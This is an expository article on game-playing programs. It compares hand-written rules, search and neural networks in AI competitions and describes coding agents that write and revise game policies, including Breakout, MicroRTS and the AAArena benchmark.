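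That program is fragile, because an extra blank line in the opponent's code would make it defect. A more flexible program called FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, by which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find the proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The theorem then gives a proof of P, so both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no such proof and defects.

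No general method can prove what every possible program will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, propose using a language model to read the other player's code and estimate what it will do. They argue that this is impractical with neural policies, which may have millions of weights. Many different lists of weights can also produce the same behavior. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list but not the policy, and a layer of 64 units can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

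In their method, a language model reads the partner's program and writes a response to it. The method runs the new program, returns any error messages and game results to the model, and lets it revise the code. Then the players swap roles. One test was the climbing game, in which both players choose from three actions and receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
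|---|---|---|---|
| You play 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| You play 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| You play 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If you think your partner is equally likely to play any of the three actions, action 1 is worth −6.3 on average and action 3 is worth 3.7. Action 3 is therefore the cautious choice, but it earns at most 6. If you can read your partner's code and see that it will play action 1, you can safely play action 1 too and get 11. The programs settled on this outcome straight away, and they also found the best outcome in two similar games.

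They did less well in a grid world where two players had to stand next to the same food and pick it up together. Some games came close to the best possible result, but the average was unstable and got worse in later rounds. The method kept the best-performing pair of programs, which came from the 16th step.

These experiments are a limited test of cooperation through code. The players shared the same interests, so neither had any reason to cheat. The experiments also didn't include a comparison with players who couldn't see each other's code, and a language model might pick the 11 in the climbing game from the payoffs alone. Unlike FairBot, the finished programs don't read the opponent's code during play, because the language model already read it when writing them.

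Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, from slightly earlier in 2025, with the same basic idea. It tests language models in games where every player can see the others' source code, mainly simple ones with a payoff table. It relies on the models' own reasoning about the code instead of repeated rounds of feedback, and it also uses open code to make cooperation depend on what the other program will do.

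A curling team has no use for this kind of cooperation, because one side's gain is the other's loss. It could pad its program with useless lines to make it harder to read, since such lines were enough to make GPT-4's explanations fail in MicroRTS. The padding would not stop an opponent from copying the program's behavior from its games. A player that wants a partner to trust its program has reason to keep the code short and plain instead.

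## Which approach wins when both enter the same competition?

Programs based on hand-written rules, search and neural networks have competed against each other in open competitions. Searching through possible future moves can strengthen both rules and networks, because a program can judge the positions it reaches with either a hand-written formula or a neural network.

### What a ranking can show

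A competition tests each program against opponents its author didn't choose, so it's harder for the author to make a favourite method look better than it is. But like the curling ladder, a competition ranks individual entries, which differ in much more than their approach.

Competitions differ in how much effort they attract. Legends of Code and Magic is a card game for AI contests. *Summarizing Strategy Card Game AI Competition* (Kowalski and Miernik, 2023), by the game's creators, reports that an online contest in 2018 drew 2,174 submissions, while no edition of the academic series that followed drew more than six new programs. The competition for the strategy game MicroRTS also attracts few entrants. Its organisers planned for about ten entries in 2025, mainly from students and people learning to code, according to IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition*.

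When a competition has few entries, one skilled entrant can decide which approach looks best. The first academic card contest, in 2019, had six entries, of which two used search and four followed rules. One search program, Coac, won 94% of its games, but the other, Marasbot, won 47% and finished behind two of the rule-based programs.

Computing limits matter too. A program has 100 milliseconds per move in MicroRTS and 200 milliseconds for most turns in the card game. These limits restrict search and large networks, while most of the rule-based card programs answered within a few milliseconds. Neither contest limits computing during training, which helps entrants who can train their programs for weeks.

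Many entries also mix approaches. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) presents LastOrder, which uses reinforcement learning to choose its large-scale actions. LastOrder won 83% of 8,484 games against programs from a 2017 competition, but this doesn't show how well a neural policy would do if it controlled every unit.

This table shows what some of the winners in MicroRTS and the card game run while they play:

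| Competition | Winner | What it runs |
|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS 2017 | LightRush | Hand-written script |
| MicroRTS 2020 | CoacAI | Hand-written rules |
| MicroRTS 2021 | Mayari | Hand-written rules |
| MicroRTS 2023 | RAISocketAI | Neural networks, without search |
| MicroRTS 2024 | TMA | Hand-written scripts, without search |
| Card game, 2019 (twice) and early 2020 | Coac | Search with hand-written evaluation |
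| Card game, later 2020 | Chad | Search that predicts the opponent's hand |
| Card game, 2021 | DrainPower | Simulation of its own turn and the reply |
| Card game, 2022 | ByteRL | Neural network, without search |

### Programs that write MicroRTS programs

Hand-written scripts won most of the first five MicroRTS competitions. Moraes and colleagues tried to beat those scripts with programs written by a computer.

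The method changes a random part of a program, plays the new version against a set of opponents and keeps the change if the score improves. Most small changes to a losing program still lose, so a single strong opponent gives the search little information about which changes help. Using every earlier program as an opponent avoids both this problem and the endless loop between the two park gates, but each new version must then play a great many games.

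The method, called 2L, keeps only the opponents that add information. Suppose one ranger program defends gate 2 and another defends gates 1 and 2. Every attack that fails against the smaller defence also fails against the larger one, so 2L drops the program with the smaller defence. If a dropped program later beats a new one, 2L adds it back to the set.

Moraes and colleagues then simulated a tournament on seven maps. Counting a draw as half a win, 2L's programs scored 72% overall, with 76% against CoacAI and 66% against Mayari. However, the researchers had generated half of the eight competitors themselves, and each 2L program was the best of eight attempts. In the real 2023 competition, which used different maps, 2L and Mayari were about even.

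### A neural champion in 2023

RAISocketAI, described in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024), was the first deep reinforcement learning program to win the microRTS competition. It used seven networks, each for particular maps or map sizes, and training them took 70 days on a graphics processor. It faced ten other entries, all readable programs, and six programs the organisers added for comparison.

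| Program | Type | Overall win rate | RAISocketAI's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayari (not eligible) | Hand-written | 82% | 65% |
| 2L (not eligible) | Computer-written | 76% | 60% |
| RAISocketAI (winner) | Neural | 72% | |
| ObiBotKenobi (second place) | Hand-written | 66% | 51% |

The neural program won the title and beat Mayari in their head-to-head games, but Mayari had the best overall record. Either could be called the strongest player, depending on whether consistency or direct results matter more.

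RAISocketAI had trained against some of the programs it faced in the competition. After training only against itself, it won 91% of games against a standard set of opponents but just 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend then trained it against CoacAI and Mayari until it won about 90% of games against each. Entrants must publish their code, so anyone can train a network against earlier champions.

The network also relied on a hand-written filter that removes illegal and pointless actions. An earlier MicroRTS network won 82% of its games with such a filter and none without it.

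RAISocketAI probably lost some games because of the time limit. On one small map, it won nearly every game in three batches and lost nearly every game in the other two. RAISocketAI skips its turn if it hasn't chosen an action within 100 milliseconds, and Goodfriend suspects that some of the competition's servers ran slowly. A simple script would have been much less likely to run out of time.

### Scripts win again in 2024

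TMA, the 2024 winner, is close to a decision tree. At every step, its top level makes two yes-or-no decisions to choose one of four hand-written scripts, which attack or defend with either workers or military units. Further rules set details such as how many workers should gather resources.

In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 and 2024 champions directly by playing 14 programs against one another on three maps and calculating a strength rating for each. If one program's rating is d higher than another's, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), ignoring any advantage from the starting side.

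| Map | RAISocketAI's rating minus TMA's | Implied chance that RAISocketAI wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.21 | 90% |
| D | 0.23 | 56% |
| I | −0.33 | 42% |
| All three | 0.51 | 62% |

RAISocketAI's network for this map size had trained on map A but not on D or I. Familiarity with the map may therefore explain much of its lead, although few games were played on each map.

An older network had the same weakness, but worse. It had trained only on map A, where its rating was almost equal to TMA's. On maps D and I, where the bases are in different places, it lost every game, even against a program that acts mostly at random.

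A script's results can also depend on details such as its starting side. On map A, CoacAI lost all ten games to a simple worker-rush script from one side and won all ten from the other. Many of these programs play the same way every time, so all ten games can be identical. Leenders and colleagues counted such repeats as a single game, but a competition that counts them separately can make a result look more certain than it is.

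They also trained two new networks with TMA among the opponents. On map A, one won all 100 games against TMA but only one of 100 against RAISocketAI, which it hadn't trained against. The other, which learned to follow commands about which units to build and similar choices, won 95 games against TMA and 33 against RAISocketAI. It also won 97 games against ObiBotKenobi, another opponent absent from training, compared with the first network's 54. A fixed command for the whole game worked about as well, so the improvement didn't come from choosing commands to suit the opponent. Practising many styles of play may have made the network more robust, but each kind of network was trained only once.

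The first network did almost as well as possible against TMA and almost as badly as possible against RAISocketAI, although those two champions are fairly close in overall strength. As in Big 2, the choice of training opponents mattered a lot.

### From search to networks in a card game

In Legends of Code and Magic, each player builds a deck and then fights with the cards, without seeing the opponent's hand. Most entries in the 2018 online contest used hand-written rules for the fighting, but the best ones used search. Search programs then won all five academic contests from 2019 to 2021.

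These programs had plenty of human knowledge built in. The cards were the same in every match, so an entrant could rank them in advance and always pick the highest-ranked card on offer. Coac did this, then searched up to three levels ahead with a hand-written formula for judging positions.

In 2022, the organisers replaced the fixed cards with 120 random ones for each match, which made prepared rankings useless. Some cards could be very strong, such as a free card that did 99 damage. Neural programs took the first three places. ByteRL won 84% of its games, while the best rule-based program won 42% and the only program built mainly on search won 39%.

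The old champions couldn't play in the new format, so the networks never met them there, and the results don't show whether random cards gave the networks their advantage. ByteRL's developers supplied a version trained for the old rules. Kowalski and Miernik tested it against the 2021 programs, and its win rate was more than 20 points higher than that of the next-best program. A well-trained network could therefore beat the search programs even with fixed cards. The earlier neural entries had been weaker, so the quality of the training probably mattered a great deal.

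### How much is search worth?

ByteRL chooses its moves without search. In September 2026, Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested whether a network with search could beat it. Rubin trained a network to copy NeteaseOPD, the 2022 runner-up, and used it as follows:

1. The network helps to build several plans for a complete turn.
2. The program guesses the opponent's hidden cards in up to 384 different ways.
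3. For each guess, it plays out a plan and one reply, and the network estimates the chance of winning from there.
4. The program averages the estimates and carries out the best plan.

The simulated players can see cards that would be hidden in a real game, so the method can favour plans that depend on seeing them. Rubin measured several features of the game, such as how often two different guesses lead to the same winner, and found that this flaw should seldom matter here.

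With search, the program beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games. The 95% confidence interval is 50.37% to 52.33%, so the lead is small but unlikely to be luck. With 1,000 games, the margin of error would have been about 3 points, too large to tell which program was stronger. Without search, the same network won only 26.8% of its games.

Search therefore added almost 25 points with no change to the network. If a rule-based program with search beats a network without it, the win may be due more to search than to the difference between rules and networks.

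Rubin's result doesn't mean the program would have won the 2022 competition. Both players used identical decks that ByteRL had chosen, so the test didn't cover deck-building. The program also needed about 900 megabytes of memory and a graphics processor, while the competition allowed 256 megabytes and provided no graphics processor during play. ByteRL needed about 37 megabytes.

Search also made the player harder to exploit. Following an earlier study, Rubin trained an attacker against ByteRL, and it won 90.1% of its games. Attackers trained the same way won 61.9% and 69.3% of their games against two versions of the search program. Those versions knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, which should have helped them, but they considered far fewer guesses than the version that beat ByteRL.

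The network that placed first in 2022 therefore had a weakness that its competition results didn't show, as KataGo did in Go. Search reduced the damage, but the attacker still won most of its games.

### A rule-based champion meets a network in GuanDan

GuanDan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two, in which players race to get rid of their cards. In *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating*, Yanggong, Pan and Wang (2024) tested their neural program, GuanZero, against the rule-based champion of China's first GuanDan AI competition. GuanZero won 82% of 1,000 rounds, then 81% when the teams swapped places and played the same deals again.

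The researchers ran this test themselves after the competition, so they had the advantage of knowing what GuanZero had to beat. They also built in human knowledge, using rules for exchanging cards between rounds and giving the network signals about three tactics that human players use. One signal shows whether a player could beat a teammate's card but might do better to pass and let the teammate keep the lead.

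GuanZero also won 75–77% of rounds against another neural program that learned by a similar method. Yanggong and colleagues credit the tactical signals for this advantage. They didn't report GuanZero's results without the signals, so other differences between the programs may have contributed.

### Which conditions helped each approach?

Long games helped hand-written programs in MicroRTS. RAISocketAI won 34% of its competition games on the largest map, compared with at least 54% on every other map. One of Goodfriend's later networks averaged about 3,500 steps per game on the largest map, almost four times as many as on the next-largest. In games that long, a network must learn from a win or loss that comes thousands of steps after the decisions that caused it. A person can avoid this problem by writing a rule to build up an army before attacking, which works well on the largest map.

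Goodfriend partly solved this problem by training a network to copy Mayari's hand-written play. This is the reverse of distilling a network into a tree. The copy won 40% of its games against Mayari on the largest map, where RAISocketAI had won none in the same kind of test. Further reinforcement learning raised the copy's average win rate across all maps from 71% to 88%, but reduced its win rate against Mayari on the largest map to 5%.

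Search needs a fast simulator and a useful way to judge positions. Rubin built a simulator that ran 443 times as many games per second as a standard one. Most of the benefit came from comparing plans for a whole turn, and looking further ahead didn't help.

Search gave less of an advantage in the 2025 competition for Planet Wars, a strategy game in which players fight over planets. According to *GECCO 2025 Results*, TeamTitans came first, winning 99% of its games. A program that searched ahead came second with 63%, while one that relied on simple rules of thumb won 59%. TeamTitans also won a later event that year, in which features such as the number of planets and the speed of transport varied at random, according to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*.

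Results have also varied within a series of similar strategy contests on the competition site Kaggle. Rule-based programs won Halite, Kore and the second season of Lux AI. A neural program won the first season of Lux AI, while the best neural program in the second season came fourth.

The winner could change if the limits did. In 2025, the microRTS competition offered an informal track for methods that need more time or extra technology. That track would suit networks like Goodfriend's later one, which needs more computation on the largest map than the 2023 contest allowed.

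## Can coding agents supply the knowledge that rules need?

The curling trees stopped improving when the language model stopped producing useful ideas, and the available routines couldn't carry out all the ideas it had produced. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and edit files, so it can write and test any routine it lacks. People used to supply most of the features, tactics and corrections in a rule-based player, but coding agents can now do much of that work.

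### How an agent reached the top score in Breakout

In May 2026, Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, described using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write programs for video games. Weng first asked it simply to write a strategy for Breakout, and the result was mediocre. It did much better when Weng asked it to maintain a whole testing process along with the program:

1. The agent tries the game's actions and works out what the observations mean.
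2. It writes code that finds the important objects, and a policy that uses them.
3. It plays full games and records the score, settings and notes for each version.
4. It studies replays to find out what went wrong.
5. It edits the policy, simplifies the code and reruns earlier tests.

Programmers call the last of these checks regression tests, which catch new rules that break something that used to work. Weng calls the whole process heuristic learning. It trains no neural network and leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the agent must store everything it learns about the game in its files.

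In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent's program predicted where the ball would land, accounting for bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. Each row below shows a version's score, the fault the agent then found, and the fix.

| Score | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball got stuck in a repeating path that hit no new bricks | After a long time without points, hit the ball off-centre |
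| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead for these balls |
| 839 | Off-centre aiming pulled the paddle away from the ball near the end | Reduce the offset as the ball gets close, and allow for the paddle's delay |
| 864 | None, as this is the maximum score | |

More accurate returns wouldn't have fixed the first fault, because the program was already good at returning the ball. The replay showed that the ball's path had to change. The agent added a rule that, after 1,024 steps without points, shifts the paddle's target by 12 pixels to one side, then the other. The last repair shrinks this shift over the ball's final eight steps, so a 12-pixel shift becomes 6 pixels when the ball is four steps away.

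These versions read the positions of the ball and paddle from the console's memory. The agent later adapted the program to use only the screen image. It took just seven games to reach 864 again because the agent had already worked out the tactics.

### Planning and a memorised route

The agent also wrote a program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The first version used a rhythmic gait and scored 2,291 on average. Correcting the robot's direction and refining the rhythm raised the average to 3,162.

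The biggest improvement came from planning. At each step, the program simulates dozens of possible small corrections to the gait, each several steps ahead. It carries out the first step of the best plan, then plans again. The final program averaged 6,006 over five episodes, with a best of 6,146. A similar mixture of gait rules and planning averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Weng describes both scores as within the range of common deep reinforcement learning results.

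The rules alone earned only about half of the final Ant score. During play, the planner used a simulator of the robot's physics, which an ordinary neural policy doesn't have. As in Rubin's card-game experiment, it would be wrong to credit the form of the policy with the gains from search. Planning also makes the program less simulatable. A person can read how it chooses an action, but could hardly work through dozens of physics simulations by hand to predict its choice.

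Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long sequences of well-timed moves, was a much weaker case. One run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 blocks of actions, with almost no reaction to the game. A small change in timing would probably ruin it. Weng suggests that such games need programs with long-term memory, search and ways to recover from mistakes, which are hard to build from ordinary if-tests.

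### How do the programs compare with neural policies?

Weng then ran the agent on 57 Atari games without human help, three times from images and three times from the console's memory. A score of 1 matches a human benchmark. After nearly ten million game steps, the agent's programs had a median score of 0.81 from images and 0.59 from memory, while neural policies trained with two standard versions of PPO had medians of about 0.88 and 0.92 at ten million. The programs were well ahead at one million steps, but the neural policies then caught up. This comparison counts game steps but not the computing the agent used to read logs and write code.

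Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, compared training times. Their language model needed 91 minutes to produce a Breakout program that scored 353, while PPO took just over three hours to reach 443. However, they note that a highly optimised neural setup can reach about 450 in 33 minutes. The program also received the positions and speeds of objects, and people helped by outlining its functions and suggesting tactics such as digging a tunnel through the bricks.

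A fairer comparison comes from fluid control, where a policy might use small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, gave coding agents and neural policies the same observations, rewards and number of simulation steps. The agents' best program scored higher than the best neural policy in eight of 13 tasks, equalled it in two and scored lower in three.

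In the cylinder task, the program did slightly worse than the best neural policy over the usual 80 steps. When the researchers extended the test to 400 steps, the program and a neural policy trained with SAC stayed stable, but a neural policy trained with PPO became unstable.

More information didn't necessarily help the agent. When Garnier and colleagues gave it measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder, its best score was −0.33, compared with −0.12 when it had only the usual sensors. The agent could write the rules, but it did better when someone had already chosen a small set of useful measurements. These results are limited evidence about competition, because the fluid doesn't adapt to defeat the controller as an opponent would.

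How well coding agents write policies depends heavily on the model. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 128 practice episodes on each of 16 single-player tasks and tested the finished policies on hidden starting conditions. GPT-5.5 came first or second on every task. On a two-legged walking task, its policy scored 249, while the other three scored between −97 and −16 and random actions scored −101. Two of the agents scored zero on three of the four grid puzzles.

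The order of practice can also matter. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write programs and increasingly difficult environments for those programs. Two standard neural methods scored close to zero in the harder grid environments, but the language models also failed when they had to write programs for the hardest environments without working through easier ones first.

### Twelve contests against human programs

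Entrants to the Tsinghua University Agent Competition write programs for a new game each year. Yang, Liu and colleagues turned 12 of these games into a benchmark called AAArena (*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, October 2026). It contains 1,920 archived programs written by people, which stay unchanged while coding agents try to overtake them.

An agent gets the rules, software tools and the code of the program ranked 40th. It can play 128 small matches, choosing its opponents and studying detailed replays. It also gets 16 evaluations against the whole pool, which return its Elo rating, rank and result against each opponent. The final score is the best evaluation, so a bad revision late in the run doesn't lower it. The researchers ran each of seven combinations of model and coding tool three times per game and reported the median.

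| Game | Type | Human programs | Rules | Best agent rank | Combinations in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | Maze collection | 44 | 219 | 1 | 4 |
| SnakeGo | Snakes and territory | 141 | 308 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollman | Maze chase | 64 | 312 | 1 | 7 |
| MoneCraft | Mining | 112 | 347 | 1 | 3 |
| AntWar | Tower defence | 114 | 368 | 5 | 0 |
| LostSpace | Survival and escape | 111 | 426 | 1 | 1 |
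| AquaWar | Combat with hidden identities | 170 | 439 | 1 | 6 |
| Generals | Territory and armies | 197 | 461 | 10 | 0 |
| Dorado | Mining and heroes | 323 | 616 | 2 | 0 |
| Miracle | Unit tactics | 253 | 581 | 6 | 0 |
| LOTA | Heroes fighting along lanes | 200 | 684 | 15 | 0 |
| AntWar2 | Tower defence with ordered moves | 191 | 1,008 | 5 | 0 |

The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, came first in six games. No combination came first in any of the other six.

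The agents generally did worse in games with longer rules, but rule length is a poor measure of how hard a game is to play well. By the same count, chess has 238 rules and Go has 125, which would make chess one of the simplest games on the list and Go the simplest. The size of the competition may also matter, since finishing first is usually harder when there are more entrants. The six games in which an agent came first had 107 human programs on average, and the other six had 213.

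First place means the highest rating, which doesn't require beating the human leader directly. More importantly for the claim about stability, the agents received feedback from the same pool that determined their final rank. The results therefore show that agents can learn to beat a large and varied set of known opponents, but not how their programs would do against new ones. Yang and colleagues left a comparison with trained neural policies to future work.

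### From 41st to second place in Dorado

One agent, running the model GLM-5.3, improved its Dorado program from rank 41 to rank 2. In Dorado, each player recruits heroes, mines gold to pay for recruits and upgrades, and tries to destroy the other player's base. The agent's early changes, mostly to attack and defence, brought it to rank 35. The next five improvements were more effective:

| Change to the program | New rank |
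|---|---|
| Stop counting dead heroes as miners, and spread the living ones out | 29 |
| Discourage heroes more strongly from sharing a mine | 18 |
| Keep track of when mines are open | 14 |
| Concentrate upgrades on two heroes while protecting mining income | 3 |
| Counterattack with one hero, but only after sustained enemy aggression | 2 |

The mining changes follow from a rule that only the fastest hero's mining rate counts when several heroes work at the same mine. Two heroes who can mine 5 and 3 units of gold per turn therefore produce 5 at the same mine and 8 at separate mines. The agent had access to this rule from the start, but its program still sent too many heroes to the same mines. The program improved when the agent saw how the rule affected real matches. The second change in the table only raised a penalty in the code from 2,000 to 5,000.

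Some plausible ideas made the program much worse. Using four heroes dropped it to rank 46, and using the Sacrifice ability unconditionally dropped it to rank 43. The agent went back to its best version each time.

### Would more practice have been enough?

Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's match budget in four of the games where it had fallen short, but more practice alone didn't take it to first place in any of them. Its rank improved from 26 to 19 in Miracle and from 9 to 6 in AntWar2, and stayed at 17 in Generals and 22 in LOTA.

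Starting again might have been more useful, at least in Miracle. In a separate experiment, GLM-5.3 reached rank 15 with the original budget and the same kind of detailed feedback. The agent may stick with an early design that later edits can't fix, though luck could also explain the difference.

Luck seems to affect the ratings a lot. Two Pacman experiments described with the same settings produced ratings of 2,097 and 2,704, a gap at which the stronger program would be expected to score about 97% against the weaker one. Smaller differences are therefore hard to interpret, such as the 31-point gap in Pacman between letting the agent choose its opponents and having it face steadily stronger ones. The evidence that detailed replays help is somewhat better, since they led to higher ratings than simple win-or-no-win reports in all three games tested.

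### Code can overfit to its opponents too

A program can specialise too narrowly without any neural training. In Core War, programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model repeatedly modify each program to defeat a single opponent. Together, these specialists could beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but a single specialist beat only about 28% of them. Evolving each new program against all its predecessors produced programs that did well against a wider range of human-written opponents.

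Hennes and colleagues replaced neural best responses with programs and found that information about opponents mattered most for the worst case. In one rock-paper-scissors test, the language model wrote the programs in a single attempt. When it was given no information about the other policies in its training set, the resulting players won by 135 points on average but lost by 614 to their hardest opponent. When it was given descriptions of those policies, the players won by 130 on average and lost by 67 at worst.

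ContRM, a self-play method, did better on both measures than even the best-balanced code version, winning by 165 on average and losing by 16 at worst. The code therefore has an advantage over the neural version, but not over every method that learns from play.

In the poker test, the opponents were a player close to the game's equilibrium, one that always called and one that folded whenever it could. The best code version had an average return of 49.3 and lost 4.4 to its hardest opponent, while the neural version averaged 13.3 and lost 58.4 to its hardest opponent. The near-equilibrium player averaged 39.8 and did not lose on average to any opponent, so the code version was slightly less safe but earned more from weak opponents.

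One program did this by estimating how often its opponent folds. In simplified form, the value of a raise is

f × pot + (1 − f) × value if called,

where f is the chance of a fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and a call would cost the bluffer 4 on average. Bluffing loses 4 against someone who never folds and wins 10 against someone who always does. It becomes profitable once the opponent folds more than 29% of the time. The program can therefore start with one general rule and adapt it to each opponent.

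PolicyEvolve, the method that Lv and colleagues used for wrestling, got some of its knowledge from people. Programs did better when the prompt explained details such as the colour of the ring's boundary. PolicyEvolve's critic could also give irrelevant advice. In one example, it criticised a program for not handling several enemies, although wrestling has only one. The program's score against a random player still rose from 0.47 to 0.55 after the revision.

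### When does a program need to search?

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the small model Gemini-2.5-Flash write code that stops a language model from making illegal moves. For 16 one-player games, they also had it write the whole policy. These programs averaged 0.870 out of 1, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2-High, a much larger model that chose every move itself. GPT-5.2-High scored higher in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties, but testing GPT-5.2-High cost hundreds of dollars, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

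Lou and colleagues didn't try this with two-player games. They argue that a player in such games must reason about its opponent's strategy, which often requires search during play. For the program to search, the agent would first have to write an accurate simulator of the game, which is difficult for text games.

AAArena suggests that agents can write strong competitive programs without much search. When Yang and colleagues classified the code of the 84 final programs, 79% of the decision code consisted of rules and hand-weighted scores for possible actions. Code that looked ahead through possible moves made up more than 10% in only seven programs, all for AntWar, AntWar2 or Generals. No agent came first in any of those games. Agents may need better search to win the harder games, but nobody tested whether adding it would help.

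### What work is left for people?

Writing and revising rules now takes much less human labour. In the fluid-control project, Codex cost about $12 per task. AAArena's agents read the rules, chose opponents, diagnosed losses and edited their programs themselves. This replaces some human work with computing. The seven combinations each used between 260 million and 1.45 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) across the 12 games. The combination that used the most tokens came first in three games, while the one that used the fewest came first in four.

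People still provide the simulator, define success and decide which information the policy may use. In one of Weng's experiments with the shooting game Doom, early versions of the policy relied on the map and on hidden information about objects. The final version had to use the screen image and a few public values, such as health and ammunition.

That program finds enemies and supplies by looking for patches of certain colours. This can work in a game with simple graphics, but real scenes are much harder. Weng can't imagine ordinary Python code recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without a neural network. For robots, Weng suggests using small networks to interpret sensor data, and using code for rules, tests and safety limits. A competitive player could combine networks and code in the same way, but only the code part of its policy would be readable.

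### Does the code stay readable?

Repeated revisions can leave a program harder to understand even when it plays better. In the project by Kuang and colleagues, the Pong program grew from 49 lines to 131, and a standard count of the separate paths through the code rose from 2 to 16. The Breakout program got slightly shorter near the end, from 134 lines to 125, so revisions don't always make a program longer.

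*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) studied longer contests, in which eight language models revised programs for six games over 15 rounds. The models kept notes in their files because they had no other memory between rounds. The number of files grew almost steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament on average, and about 18 of them were never used again after the round in which it created them. OpenAI's o3 created fewer than five and still finished third overall, so an agent can do well without creating many files.

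For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds included edits that neither the match logs nor the model's own tests supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, and o3 in only about 20%. The models also struggled to recover from losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of that drop is expected, because rounds that follow a loss are more likely to be against strong opponents.

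The study tested models from 2025, and none reached the top of either of two ladders of human programs. AAArena shows that newer agents can top some human ladders, but it measures playing strength, not how easily a person could understand or maintain the winning code.

Agents can also simplify their code as they develop it. Weng's instructions for the Atari games required the agent to do this after each new best score and check that the score didn't fall. Weng warns that a program that only accumulates fixes will eventually become a "big ball of mud" that nobody dares to change. Garnier and colleagues likewise had their agents remove unnecessary branches and test the simpler versions.

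One of the resulting programs controls waves in a thin film of liquid. It measures the shape of each wave upstream and waits 11 steps before responding, because the wave takes time to reach the area that matters. When the researchers doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the program's structure and changed only a few numbers, including the delay, which it cut to eight steps. An engineer can follow that reasoning, but the formula that describes the wave's shape also contains weights such as 0.9217264, which came from the search and have no clear physical meaning.
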